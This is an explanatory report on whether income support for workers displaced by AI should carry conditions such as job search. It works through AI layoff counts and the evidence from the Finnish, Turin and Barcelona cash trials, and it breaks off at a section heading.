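# Conditional or unconditional income support for workers displaced by AI

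## Kinds of condition and the scale of AI job loss so far

Income support for displaced workers is money that a government or charity pays to people who lost their jobs because their employer no longer needs a person to do the work. Most rich countries already pay some, and they usually require recipients to look for work, train, or accept a suitable job. A smaller number of schemes, including basic income, pay without conditions. The debate over conditions is much older than AI, but AI has revived it because the technology could end jobs in many occupations at once, and nobody knows how many of the people affected will find other work. Researchers have tested parts of the question in randomized trials, but almost none of the trials enrolled people who had lost work to AI.

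### Four cheques for one worker

Ruth, a hypothetical worker, earned 3,000 a month (the currency doesn't matter) answering customers' calls for an insurer until the firm began using an AI system to answer them. Depending on where she lives, she might receive any of four payments.

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's old wage for a limited time, at most 26 weeks in most American states. Workers qualify if they have a sufficient work record and their employer ended the job, and they generally have to stay available for work and keep looking for it. Means-tested welfare goes to households whose income, and often savings, fall below a set limit, so a displaced worker whose spouse earns well may get nothing. Many versions also require recipients to work, train or look for a job.

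Wage insurance covers part of the gap between an old wage and a lower new one, and pays only those who take a job. If Ruth finds work at 2,000 a month and the scheme covers half of the 1,000 gap, she gets 500 a month on top of her pay. A basic income is a regular payment to individuals with no duties and no income test. It is "universal" if everyone gets it. Ruth would receive a universal basic income before losing her job, while out of work and after finding a new one.

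People who argue about "conditional" support can mean different things by the word. An eligibility condition is a fact about a person that qualifies them for payment, such as having lost a job to a named cause. A conduct condition is something they must do to keep the payment, such as attending appointments. An income test lowers the payment as their income rises. A sanction is a cut in benefit for failing a conduct condition. Income tests and sanctions are easy to confuse because both reduce the payment, but only a sanction is a response to breaking a rule.

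| Payment | Eligibility condition | Conduct condition | Income test | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Work record; employer ended the job | Usually to be available and look for work | Usually on her own earnings only | Benefit stops or shrinks for a time |
| Means-tested welfare | Residence; sometimes age or children | Varies from none to compulsory work | On household income, often savings too | Varies with the duty |
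| Wage insurance | Lost a job; new job pays less | To work | Often a ceiling on the new wage | None as such; payment ends with the job |
| Universal basic income | Residence or citizenship | None | None | None |

From here on, "unconditional support" means payment with no conduct condition. It may still be limited to certain people or shrink as their earnings rise. A payment reserved for workers who lost their jobs to AI would therefore count as unconditional if it required nothing of them afterwards, even though most applicants would not qualify.

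In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) proposes one conditional and one unconditional scheme for the AI economy. Her AI Adjustment Insurance would extend unemployment benefits for workers who lose jobs to AI and give them retraining and wage insurance. Her Digital Dividend would pay everyone a small sum from a tax on the digital sector, and governments could raise it if jobs became scarce across the economy. The insurance, which Marinescu calls "conditional", has two kinds of condition. Eligibility depends on why the job ended, and the wage insurance also sets a conduct requirement, that recipients be working. A government could adopt either condition without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

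### What the money does to the decision to work

Economists usually expect a benefit to affect work in two ways. The income effect comes from having more money. With 1,000 a month, Ruth can afford to work fewer hours or hold out longer for a job that suits her. The substitution effect comes from a change in what work pays. If the agency takes back part of the benefit when she earns, each hour of work brings in less, so she loses less income by working fewer hours.

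How strong the substitution effect is depends partly on the withdrawal rate, the share of each extra unit of earnings that the agency takes back through a lower benefit. For someone deciding whether to take a job at all, the more useful number is the participation tax rate, the share of the new job's pay that she loses to taxes and reduced benefits:

participation tax rate = (taxes on the new pay + benefit lost) ÷ gross pay

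Suppose Ruth has a benefit of 1,000 a month and an offer of a job at 2,000, and leave taxes out for the moment.

| Withdrawal rate | Benefit lost | Benefit kept | Total income in work | Participation tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 35% | 700 | 300 | 2,300 | 35% |
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0% |

In the top row, a withdrawal rate of 100 percent produces a participation tax rate of only 50 percent because the benefit can't fall below zero. Ruth gains nothing from her first 1,000 of pay and keeps all of the second 1,000. If the offer were for a half-time job at 1,000 a month, her participation tax rate would be 100 percent in the top row and would stay at 35 and 0 percent in the others. Full withdrawal takes the largest share of pay from small jobs, which are often the ones people take on the way back into work.

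Taxes raise all three rates. If she pays 20 percent of her wage in tax, the numerator rises by 400 in each case, and the rates become 70, 55 and 20 percent. Wage insurance lowers the rates because she receives it only if she takes the job. A supplement of 500 would cut the 50 percent rate in the top row to 25 percent.

A government that lets everyone keep 1,000 a month whatever they earn, as in the bottom row, has to fund the payments. If it does so by raising income tax, the tax part of the formula grows for every worker in the country. A trial with a few thousand participants and outside funding does not include that tax increase.

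The formula doesn't include conduct conditions, so Ruth's participation tax rate is the same whether or not she has to send off five applications a week. The requirement takes up her time and tries her patience, which makes the benefit less pleasant to live on, and it may also prompt her to search earlier or more widely. It could backfire if she spends her days on applications she knows are hopeless, or takes a poor job to get away from the caseworker. Theory doesn't determine which of these effects is larger, or how large the income and substitution effects are. Marinescu reads the research as showing that generous support generally discourages work only to a limited extent, and thinks this concern matters less if AI makes jobs lastingly scarce.

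### Testing the condition and nothing else

A researcher could test whether a duty to look for work gets people like Ruth into jobs by assigning them to two groups by lottery. Both groups would get the same benefit for the same number of months, with the same withdrawal rate and access to a counsellor, but only one would have the duty, backed by a sanction. Any difference between the groups beyond chance would then be due to the duty.

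Real trials often depart from this in one of two ways. Sometimes the group with the duty also gets a service, because governments like to combine duties with an activation programme: courses, counselling, work placements or community projects meant to bring recipients closer to work. If that group then finds more jobs, the trial can't separate the effect of the compulsion from the effect of the services. A government that read the result as a case for compulsion might keep the sanctions and cut the counsellors, even though the counselling may have been what helped.

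In other trials the group without the duty also gets more money. The organisers may pay it a larger sum, or let it keep the benefit after finding work while the comparison group loses it. In Ruth's example, moving from the top row of the table to the bottom one raises her income in work by 1,000 a month. If a trial makes that change and drops the duty at the same time, the better reward for working may raise employment while the missing duty lowers it, and the two effects can cancel out, so that the trial finds no effect. Cash pilots whose comparison group receives little or nothing are the extreme case. They measure the effect of the money, but they can't show what would have happened if the same money had come with a duty.

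One way to separate the effect of the duty from that of the service is to assign people to four groups (duty and service, duty alone, service alone, or neither) and pay everyone the same amount. Researchers can then also check whether the duty and service work better together. This design needs many more participants and an agency willing to treat similar people in four different ways.

Even in a well-designed experiment, some people don't do what they were assigned to do. Suppose researchers choose 1,000 unemployed people by lottery and require them to attend a course, while another 1,000 have no such requirement. Only 600 of the first group attend. A year later, 440 people in the first group have jobs, against 400 in the second. The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference in outcomes between the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not people did what they were assigned to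 do. Here it is 44 percent minus 40 percent, or 4 percentage points. Comparing only the 600 attenders with the second group would be misleading, because people who attend are probably keener or healthier than people who don't.

Researchers sometimes divide the 4 points by the 60 percent who attended, and report an effect of 6.7 points on those who took the course. This assumes that the assignment changed nothing for the 400 who stayed away. That may be reasonable for a voluntary course, but it is hard to believe when people are threatened with losing their benefit, since some will take a job to avoid the course. For conduct conditions, the intention-to-treat figure is usually safer. It is also close to what a minister needs to know, because a government can't guarantee that people will follow the rules it imposes.

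A simple comparison of groups can also miss crowding out, where one jobseeker takes a job that another would otherwise have had. If a duty makes Ruth apply first and she gets a job that would have gone to a man in the comparison group, her group has one more person in work and his has one fewer, but total employment has not changed.

The four measures used to assess the programmes below are employment, wellbeing, administrative burden and political durability. Employment, the main outcome in most trials, covers whether people work, how much, and for what pay. Wellbeing covers mental health, stress and life satisfaction, mostly measured through surveys. Administrative burden includes the staff needed to check compliance, the hours claimants spend proving it, and errors that cut off people who followed the rules. Political durability is whether a programme outlasts the government or donor that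 began it. A randomised trial can't test durability, so the evidence for it has to come from history.

### How many jobs AI has ended

AI's effects on employment are already visible in several trades, including Ruth's. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at the bank Goldman Sachs think AI is holding down employment in customer service, marketing, graphic design and some technology jobs. The economists count 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month.

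That is small relative to the whole labour market. The United States had 6.9 million unemployed people in November 2026, according to official figures in J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026), so three and a half years of AI layoffs equal about 3 percent of that number. The unemployment rate that month was 4.0 percent, but this offers little reassurance. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. A displaced worker who gives up looking no longer counts as unemployed. These figures don't show how many of those who left had lost work to AI.

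The layoff count depends on what employers choose to say. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off staff find new jobs, keeps a separate tally of announced cuts. In May 2026 employers cited AI for a record 38,579 of them, and in October for 1,265, the lowest figure of the year. Lichtenberg took the October number as a sign that the count had flattened. In November companies blamed AI for 28 percent of all cuts, with consumer-goods makers and insurers now citing it alongside technology firms (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). That is roughly 21,000 jobs. Swings this large probably reflect the timing of a few large announcements, since the use of AI in business surely didn't collapse over the summer and return in the autumn.

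The two tallies also differ slightly. Challenger's total since 2023 was 214,218 by the end of November, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a summary of the firm's report by the Chinese financial portal 中财网. Without November, the total is about 193,000, some 15,000 below Goldman's figure.

Such counts may be too high. A company may blame AI for layoffs because that sounds better to investors than weak sales. It may also be cutting staff to pay for AI that doesn't yet do their work. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. Announced cuts are also only plans, and some are years away. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) mentions that Procter & Gamble intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs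 of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) doubts the attributions to AI because there is little evidence that AI has raised productivity at work. That objection seems weaker, since a firm can lay people off because it hopes for gains it hasn't yet seen.

The counts also understate job losses, perhaps by more than they overstate them, because they leave out hiring freezes, vacancies that a company never posts and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's own model, designed to capture the net effect, put the drag in AI-affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June, more than twice the average rate of announced layoffs. A graduate whom no call centre will hire has not lost a job, so a programme reserved for people laid off because of AI would exclude her even if she could prove that AI was the cause. Some new work has also appeared. Goldman estimates that construction employment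 tied to data centres has run 319,000 above trend since 2022. That work is unlikely to help Ruth much, and it ends when the buildings are finished.

Workers who lose their jobs seem to be taking longer to find new ones. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that Goldman found the search takes about five extra weeks, with workers 35 and over hit hardest. Cameron, in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, reports that the bank's economists expect the larger displacement after 2027.

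Little research has examined whether existing benefits suit these workers. California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work* describes a project that will compare how often workers in AI-exposed jobs claim unemployment insurance, how long they stay on it, and how larger or longer benefits would affect their later employment and earnings. The project has not yet published results. For now, the evidence on duties comes from people who lost work for other reasons, many of whom had been unemployed for much longer than Ruth.

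## Finland's benefit without a duty to seek work

In January 2017 the Finnish government began paying €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people. They no longer had to look for work to get the money, and they kept it if they found a job. Most received about as much while out of work as they had on the ordinary benefit, so the experiment comes closer than most basic income trials to testing the effect of a duty to seek work. The test is still imperfect, mainly because a large share of the 2,000 kept doing what the old rules required.

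### The payment and who received it

Kela, the state agency that pays Finland's basic social benefits, drew the 2,000 participants by lottery from 175,222 people aged 25 to 58 who had received the minimum unemployment benefit in November 2016. The other 173,222 stayed on that benefit and became the comparison group. Under a law Parliament had passed for the experiment, nobody could volunteer or refuse, and researchers could follow both groups through official registers. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021), the main study of employment, used those registers.

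The comparison group's benefit was €697 a month before tax, or about €560 after tax. To keep it, people had to register with the public job office and agree on an employment plan, which might include applying for jobs, getting a health check or joining an activation programme. Those who broke the plan could lose benefits. Supervision was fairly light, with a caseworker calling about every three months, usually for ten to twenty minutes. The basic income had none of these conditions, and recipients didn't have to apply for it.

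Work also paid better under the basic income. Kela cut the comparison group's benefits by half of any earnings above €300 a month, while the basic income stayed at €560 whatever the wage. For a job at €2,000 a month, the average participation tax rate (the share of the new pay lost to taxes and reduced benefits) fell from 65.5 to 42.5 percent, so a person taking that job gained about €1,150 a month instead of €690. For a job at €1,000, the rate fell less, from 53.1 to 41.3 percent. Nobody's income tax went up to pay for this, and Verho and colleagues point out that no realistic national scheme could increase the gain from working by as much.

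Ruth, the call-centre worker, would probably not have been eligible for the experiment. The law excluded people on earnings-related unemployment insurance, which Finnish workers with a recent work record can get for up to 400 weekdays if they belong to an unemployment fund. In 2017 it averaged €1,371 a month. About 85 percent of the people in the experiment were on a means-tested benefit for those who had used up their insurance or never qualified for it. On average they had worked 24 days and earned about €1,900 in 2016. A third had only basic schooling, a quarter had a foreign mother tongue, and one in six had a health problem that the job office thought would make work harder to find. The results therefore apply better to Ruth a year and a half after her layoff, when her insurance has run out and she still has no job, than to her first months of looking.

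### Employment in the first year

In *Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, a plan written shortly before the data arrived, Hämäläinen, Kanninen and Verho (2018) made no firm prediction about employment. Besides the income and substitution effects, they expected less paperwork to make people more willing to accept short jobs. They also expected that dropping the monitoring, programmes and sanctions would reduce employment if these had been moving people into jobs faster. They warned that with only 2,000 recipients, they could reliably detect a change of about 8.6 working days a year, or 11 percent, but might miss anything smaller.

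In 2017 the comparison group averaged 49 days in employment. The basic income group averaged 1.5 days more, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.3 days fewer to 5.4 days more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Average earnings in the two groups differed by €9 over the year. When Verho and colleagues also counted very low-paid jobs, which their main measure leaves out, the difference in days worked was 3.3, which could also be due to chance.

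That is a weak response to such a large change in the financial reward for working. In the 1990s a Canadian trial, the Self-Sufficiency Project, offered long-term welfare recipients a temporary top-up if they took full-time work. Verho and colleagues calculate that if the Finns had responded as strongly as the Canadians, their employment would have risen by about 25 percent, but the Finnish data rule out an increase above 11 percent. They suggest one explanation: the Finnish scheme gave its biggest reward at wages of €1,700 a month and up, and many of these people may not have been able to get such a job. If so, the obstacle for many of them was finding an employer, which a larger reward for working does little to solve.

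Ylikännö (2019), one of the experiment's evaluators, argued that if duties keep people working, work should have fallen clearly among those freed from them, but it did not. This is a fair reply to people who thought an unconditional benefit would cause a mass exit from the labour market. It is less persuasive about duties themselves, because the reward for working changed at the same time and it is unclear how many people really stopped following the old rules.

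### The 2018 reform

The gap grew in the second year. The comparison group averaged 77 days in employment and the basic income group averaged 6.6 days more (interval 1.3 to 11.9), a difference that chance alone is unlikely to explain. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health and Kela summarised the official report in *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020), which put the difference at 6 days for the twelve months from November 2017.

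On 1 January 2018, the government introduced an "activation model" that changed the rules for the comparison group but hardly affected people on the basic income. According to *Evaluation of the experiment* (Jauhiainen, Kangas and colleagues, 2021), an unemployed person had three months to work at least 18 hours, earn at least €241 from a business, or spend five days in training or another job-office service. Anyone who did none of these lost 4.65 percent of their benefit for the next three months. The cut applied to the comparison group's whole benefit, but for people on the basic income it applied only to any supplement they claimed on top of the €560.

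The two groups were still comparable because a lottery had formed them, but from 2018 the comparison group was on a harsher benefit than before. This could have biased the estimate in either direction. If the threat of a cut pushed the comparison group into work, it narrowed the gap, and the basic income alone would have raised employment by more than 6.6 days. If it pushed them onto courses when they would otherwise have been applying for jobs, it widened the gap. Verho and colleagues add that the public row over the reform drew attention to small jobs, and that people on the basic income had more to gain from taking one. The basic income group's lead of about two percentage points in monthly employment appeared just as the reform began, which suggests the reform may have contributed, though people might also need a year to act on a new benefit.

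There is little evidence on the model itself. The newspaper Kansan Uutiset reported that researchers could not reliably estimate its effect because it applied to all the unemployed at once, so there was no comparison group. Employment among people on Kela's benefits did not rise after the model came in. If the model really had no effect on their employment, it did not mask a larger effect of the basic income. *Mieluummin porkkanaa ja asiakkaan kuuntelemista kuin keppiä* (roughly, "rather carrots and listening to the client than the stick") describes a survey answered by 755 job-office staff, most of whom wanted to abolish the model.

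The model also cost money to run. According to *Aktiivimallin purkaminen* (2019), a document in the Finnish parliament's files on abolishing it, abolition would save €10 million in running costs at job offices, €3.5 million at Kela and €25 million in services. It would increase spending on unemployment benefit by €51.1 million and reduce spending on social assistance and housing benefit by €12 million. On those figures, leaving aside a linked change to waiting days, the condition saved about €39 million in benefits and cost about €38.5 million to operate. Kansan Uutiset reported that the saving came from cutting the benefits of just over a third of recipients. The government abolished the model at the end of 2019.

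### How many people gave up the duties

The basic income did not include the supplement that parents received with the ordinary benefit. Because of that supplement, 42 percent of the 2,000 participants had been receiving more than the basic income before the experiment, and they stood to lose between €90 and €170 a month. Kela let them claim the difference as unemployment benefit, but those who did had to follow the usual rules. The experiment therefore raised these parents' reward for working without removing their duties, although they could now lose only the supplement if sanctioned.

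Many people without children also stayed in the system. Verho and colleagues think the main reason was money, since someone in an activation programme could receive €9 a day tax-free for expenses, and often a further €4.74, on top of a benefit of €32.40. They also suspect that online claim forms had become so easy that people kept filling them in when they no longer needed to.

Behaviour changed much less than the rules did. Jauhiainen and colleagues report that about 47 percent of the basic income group were still claiming unemployment benefit at the end of 2017, against 63 percent of the comparison group.

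| In 2017 | Comparison group | Basic income group |
|---|---|---|
| Days in activation programmes | 110 | 97 |
| Agreed an employment plan | 70% | 65% |
| Received a sanction notice | 9% | 11% |

Programme days fell by only about 11 percent. The slightly higher rate of sanction notices makes sense because recipients kept their €560 whatever the job office decided, though it's surprising that the difference wasn't larger.

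The experiment could have missed a quite harmful effect on the people who gave up the duties, or a helpful one. The gap in claiming was 16 percentage points, so the experiment released only about 320 of the 2,000 recipients from duties they would otherwise have had. If losing the duties cut those people's work by 12 days a year each, about a quarter of the comparison group's average, the average fall across all 2,000 would be about 2 days. That is within the first-year confidence interval, and a small increase in work from the better reward for working would cancel it.

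Verho and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion that seems sound. They had worried that a large gain from better incentives and a large loss from dropping duties might have cancelled out. Since so few people used their freedom to stay away, the loss can't have been large, so the gain can't have been either. A government can learn something from this about incentives for the long-term unemployed, but much less about what would happen if people did stop looking for work.

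In the experiment, many people also attended activation programmes without being forced to, apparently because they received supplements for attending. A government may therefore not need sanctions to fill its courses. It is less clear that full courses are desirable, since Verho and colleagues suspect that the supplements encourage people to wait for the next programme instead of looking for a job.

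*Design and Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* (2022) reports that employment improved only among couples with children, even though parents gained less from working than single people did and had more reason to keep following the old rules. Perhaps a better financial reward for working is most effective alongside a duty to seek work. But the subgroups were small, and Verho and colleagues found no reliable gain in any of those they examined before the 2018 reform, so this is at most an idea for another trial.

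### Mental health

In a telephone survey in the last months of 2018, people on the basic income were more satisfied with their lives than the comparison group, reported less stress and loneliness, and had more trust in other people and in institutions. Hiilamo and Oberndorfer (2025), in *Partial basic income has positive and no heterogenous effects on mental health*, analysed five questions from the same survey about anxiety, low mood and feeling well over the past four weeks. In the basic income group, 16 percent scored badly enough to count as having poor mental health, against 24 percent of the comparison group. After adjusting for background differences, the gap was still 8 percentage points, with an interval from 3 to 12. They found no good evidence that the gap differed by age, sex, education or family type.

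Differences in who answered the phone survey may have biased its results. Only 31 percent of the basic income group and 20 percent of the comparison group gave an interview. People with foreign mother tongues made up a quarter of those in the experiment but only about a tenth of those who answered. Weighting can correct for language and age, which the registers record, but not for mood. Recipients who felt the money had helped them may have been more willing to talk, and so may people in the comparison group who were unhappy at having missed out. Nobody surveyed either group before the experiment, so there are no earlier scores for comparison. The comparison group had also just spent most of a year under the activation model, which may have made them feel worse.

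Registers avoid the problem of non-response. Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho (2025), in *Health effects of cash transfers*, examined prescriptions and hospital visits, and found that the experiment reduced the use of psychotropic drugs, which include antidepressants and sleeping pills, by 8 to 11 percent. Outpatient visits for mental health in specialist care may also have fallen. They found no effect on other kinds of illness. This is good evidence that the improvement was real, but the effect is much smaller than in the survey, where the share with poor mental health was a third lower. The two measures differ, since many people feel bad without taking drugs for it, but the smaller figure comes from data that cover everyone.

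Hämäläinen and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to higher income. The experiment raised average income by 9 to 11 percent, partly because the first basic income payment arrived in the same month as the last payment of the old benefit, and partly because people who worked kept the €560. Most recipients continued to claim unemployment benefit and meet its duties, so the absence of duties is unlikely to have caused the improvement.

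The payments ended in December 2018, as the law required. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* (Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues, 2026) followed both groups through 2020. During the experiment, the basic income group had been 2.8 percentage points more likely to have a job at the end of the year, 5.6 points less likely to receive social assistance and 1.5 points less likely to see someone in primary care about their mental health. In 2019 and 2020, all three gaps were close to zero, and the basic income group's disposable income was now about €350 a year below the comparison group's. Salokangas and colleagues conclude that the effects had largely faded, though this is less clear for psychotropic drugs. The gap in the share of people buying them shrank only from 1.6 to 1.3 points, and the later estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

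### The claim of identical payments

Santens, a campaigner for basic income, gives a simpler account that many readers will have seen in his blog post *Finland Gave Two Groups Identical Payments. One Experienced 33% Better Mental Health*. He attributes the whole difference between Hiilamo and Oberndorfer's 24 and 16 percent to the lack of conditions.

The basic income group received more money than the comparison group, by an average of €131 a month in 2017 and €172 in 2018, according to figures cited by Hiilamo and Oberndorfer. The rules also differed less in practice than Santens suggests, since nearly half of the basic income recipients were still claiming the ordinary benefit after a year. In 2018 the comparison group's rules became stricter, so some of the gap in outcomes may reflect harm from the new sanctions rather than an effect of the basic income.

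Santens's argument has some support, because the extra money went mostly to people who found work. Salokangas and colleagues show that recipients who were still unemployed at the end of 2018 had about the same income as their counterparts in the comparison group, while those with jobs were €5,900 ahead. "Identical payments" is therefore nearly accurate for people who stayed out of work. They may well have worried less knowing that €560 would arrive whatever a caseworker thought of them, even if they kept attending courses for the supplement. People can stay in the programmes without fearing a sanction, so the high attendance doesn't quite establish money as the explanation.

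Comparing only the people who stayed unemployed wouldn't separate the two explanations either, because the experiment may have changed which people stayed unemployed. Finland would have needed a third group of people who had to look for a job but kept the €560 when they worked. The researchers who advised the government asked for several groups, but those would have differed in tax rates and payment size. The government rejected that proposal because it wanted to start on time.

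## Turin and Barcelona: cash alone or cash with a programme

Finland changed recipients' duties and the reward for working at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. Two trials in southern Europe gave some poor families cash alone and others the same cash with an activation programme. In Turin, men in families that had to attend courses later earned more, while cash alone made no detectable difference to earnings. In Barcelona, cash reduced employment, and adding a programme didn't prevent the drop.

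### The Turin courses

Ufficio Pio, a Turin charity funded by the bank foundation Compagnia di San Paolo, began paying an unconditional grant to poor families with young children in 2008. In 2015 it asked a team of economists to redesign the grant to do more to lift families out of poverty. *The Impact of a Conditional Cash Transfer Program on Households' Well-Being* (Del Boca, Pronzato and Sorrenti, 2018) is the first of the team's two papers describing the result.

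From April to December 2016, a lottery divided about 1,500 eligible families into three groups of roughly 500. The comparison group got no money. The cash-only group got €2,500 to €3,500, depending on the number of children. The course group could get the same amount, but one adult had to attend two courses to receive most of it.

Both cash groups got €500 on admission and two more payments of €1,000 to €1,500 over about the next six months. The charity made each later payment to the course group only if someone in the family had attended at least 75 percent of a course, which meant four of its five two-hour meetings. Nearly every family met this condition. Each later payment came to at least €125 per hour of required attendance, while working fathers in the comparison group earned under €10 an hour.

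About half the families took a course on finding a job, and most of the others took one on combining work with family life. The job-search course covered how employers recruit and how employment agencies and job websites work, and an instructor helped each participant write a CV. The work-and-family course also helped parents apply for childcare, which was free for these families. Other courses dealt with household budgeting and parenting. Nobody had to apply for a job or accept one, so the conduct condition was much lighter than for most unemployment benefits.

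The families were very poor. Their average score on the Italian means test was about what a couple with two children would get if they earned €4,700 a year. Around 70 percent of the mothers weren't Italian citizens, and in half of the couples neither partner had a job.

### Earnings in the official records

Aparicio Fenoll and Quaranta (2022), in *How to Best Fight Poverty*, matched the adults in these families to social security records for 2011 to 2020. They compared the change in each group's annual earnings from registered jobs since before the trial with the change in the comparison group.

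| Year | Courses and cash, all adults | Courses and cash, men | Courses and cash, women | Cash only, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | +€434 | +€1,030 | −€26 | +€153 |
| 2017 | +€469 | +€1,254 | −€141 | −€36 |
| 2018 | +€412 | +€1,229 | −€227 | +€85 |
| 2019 | +€552 | +€1,436 | −€142 | +€124 |
| 2020 | +€182 | +€508 | −€82 | +€42 |

The average adult earned about €2,200 a year from registered work, so €434 is a gain of about a fifth. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly €50 to €820 for 2016, and from just below zero to about €1,130 for 2019. The pandemic disrupted the 2020 figures.

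All of the gain in earnings came from men. In every year from 2016 to 2019, men's earnings rose more in the course group than in the cash-only group, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. For men and women together, the evidence that courses and cash did better than cash alone was weaker while the programme ran, and the difference after it ended could easily have been due to chance. Cash alone had no detectable effect on men's or women's earnings in any year.

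The course group's low starting point is a reason for caution. Its adults earned an average of €1,468 in 2015, against €1,750 in the comparison group. Because the groups were assigned by lottery, this gap arose by chance, and such gaps tend to shrink. For example, a man who earned little in 2015 because a contract had ended might have found another job in 2016 without any course. If the course group had only caught up with the comparison group, a comparison with 2015 would have shown a gain of €282, almost two-thirds of the €434, even if the courses had no effect.

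Aparicio Fenoll and Quaranta reduce this problem by using average earnings from 2011 to 2015 as their starting point. On that average, adjusted for age, sex and family circumstances, the course group earned only about €104 less than the comparison group. If €104 of the later gain was catching up, about €330 remains for 2016 and about €450 for 2019. Men in the course group had no shortfall to make up, because they had earned slightly more than men in the comparison group.

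The men's figures have a different weakness. Aparicio Fenoll and Quaranta measured each year against 2011 and found no statistically reliable trend before the lottery, but their estimates were large. The course group's men had gained €753 on the comparison group by 2015 and €1,481 by 2016. About half of the apparent improvement therefore came before there were any courses, although both figures have wide margins of error.

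The men's gain also appeared surprisingly early, reaching more than two-thirds of its 2019 level in 2016. Families admitted in April 2016 would have finished their first course that summer at the earliest, and those admitted in December couldn't have finished one until 2017. The courses probably helped some men, but the true gain may be a good deal smaller than the estimates in the table.

### What mothers told the interviewers

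A year after admission, students interviewed the mother of the youngest child in each family about her own work and her partner's. *Cash Transfer Programs and Household Labor Supply* (Del Boca, Pronzato and Sorrenti, 2020) reports that 56 percent of fathers in the comparison group had worked in the previous week. The share was 8 percentage points higher in the course group, and fathers there worked 4.5 more hours a week. In the cash-only group, the differences were 2 points and less than half an hour. Mothers' employment barely changed in either group.

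The interviews and the official records therefore agree about men. The interviews covered unregistered work, which was common among these families and doesn't appear in the records, and the records covered the 28 percent of families who weren't interviewed. But both studies use the same lottery, so if the course group happened to include more men who were about to find work, both would show a gain even if the course had no effect.

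It's less clear why the courses helped fathers and not mothers. Del Boca and colleagues suggest that traditional ideas about who looks after children may have held mothers back. In their 2018 paper, they found that the courses raised job search by 22 points among mothers without a partner working 20 hours or more a week. In their 2020 paper, which counted all mothers, the effect was zero. They also think families made useful contacts on the courses. Each family chose which adult attended, so a father may have found work through someone his wife met on the course, but the trial offers little direct evidence of this.

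Families' finances improved too. In the comparison group, 8 percent had saved anything in the past year. The share was 7 points higher in the course group and 2 points higher in the cash-only group. Families in the course group were 8 points less likely to need financial help from others, while cash alone brought no such improvement. Worry about the future fell by 7 points in the course group and 3 points in the cash-only group, a difference too small to show that the courses themselves reduced worry.

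### Barcelona's guaranteed income

Barcelona's city council ran a more generous and more complicated trial, called B-MINCOME, in ten poor neighbourhoods. Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos (2023), in *The Employment Effects of Generous and Unconditional Cash Support*, compared 822 households selected for payments by public lottery with 378 that were not selected. From December 2017 to October 2019, the city topped up the selected households' incomes to an estimate of what they needed to live on. Households that received money got an average of €492 a month, when the minimum wage was €826. Over 23 months that comes to about €11,300, roughly four times the Turin grant.

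The lottery also determined how quickly the city reduced the benefit as a household's income rose. For 335 households, each extra euro of income reduced the benefit by a euro. The other 487 lost 25 cents of benefit for each extra euro up to €250 a month and 35 cents for each euro above that.

Suppose a couple with two children had no income and received the maximum benefit, about €1,297 a month. If one of them took a minimum-wage job, full withdrawal would cut the benefit by €826 and leave the family no better off, a participation tax rate of 100 percent before income tax. Under partial withdrawal, the family would lose about €264 in benefit and be about €562 better off, a rate of 32 percent.

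The lottery also assigned 376 of the 822 households to an activation plan and left 446 with cash alone. Of the households with a plan, 276 were in a community programme meant to involve people in neighbourhood life. The other 100 were in a programme that trained people to start a social enterprise or gave them work experience in one.

Another plan, more like a conventional route back to work, combined 340 hours of vocational training with a full-time job for a year (Riutort, Laín and Julià, 2023, *Basic Income at Municipal Level*). Verlaat and colleagues left out the 150 households assigned to this plan because of problems in carrying it out, so their results don't show whether activation aimed at ordinary jobs would have worked.

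### Fewer recipients in work

Each household chose one member, the main recipient, to receive the money. Three months before the payments ended, 47 percent of the corresponding people in the comparison group were working. The share was 9.5 percentage points lower in the households selected for payments, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 16 points. This intention-to-treat effect includes the 13 percent of selected households that never joined. Social security records show almost the same fall, 9.0 points, which is reassuring because survey response rates differed, at 80 percent for the selected households and 65 percent for the comparison group.

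The payments seem mainly to have kept people from starting jobs. Before the lottery, about 40 percent of the comparison group had work, as did a slightly smaller share of those selected for payments. Two years later, employment had risen to 47 percent in the comparison group but stayed near 38 percent in the selected group. These averages could hide people both starting and leaving jobs, but they don't suggest that people left work in large numbers.

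Recipients here didn't get better jobs, although supporters of unconditional cash sometimes hope it will let people hold out for them. The share of main recipients in full-time work fell by 5.8 percentage points, and the share with a permanent contract by 5 points. Employment was still somewhat lower six months after the last payment. Verlaat and colleagues suggest that time out of work may have made recipients less employable, or that social workers may have steered them towards other benefits. The ”la Caixa” Foundation describes a project that will follow recipients' employment and their children's education five years after the trial, but it has no results yet.

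Most of the fall in employment may have been among parents. In households without children, the estimated fall was only 0.3 to 2.3 points, depending on the age cutoff Verlaat and colleagues used for children. In households with children it was 11 to 15 points larger. Nearly three-quarters of the main recipients were women, and many may have used the money to spend more time looking after their children. If so, families gained something they valued from some of the lost employment. But the trial didn't measure time use in enough detail to confirm this, and the difference between the two groups was statistically clear for only some of the age cutoffs.

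### What the plans and the withdrawal rates changed

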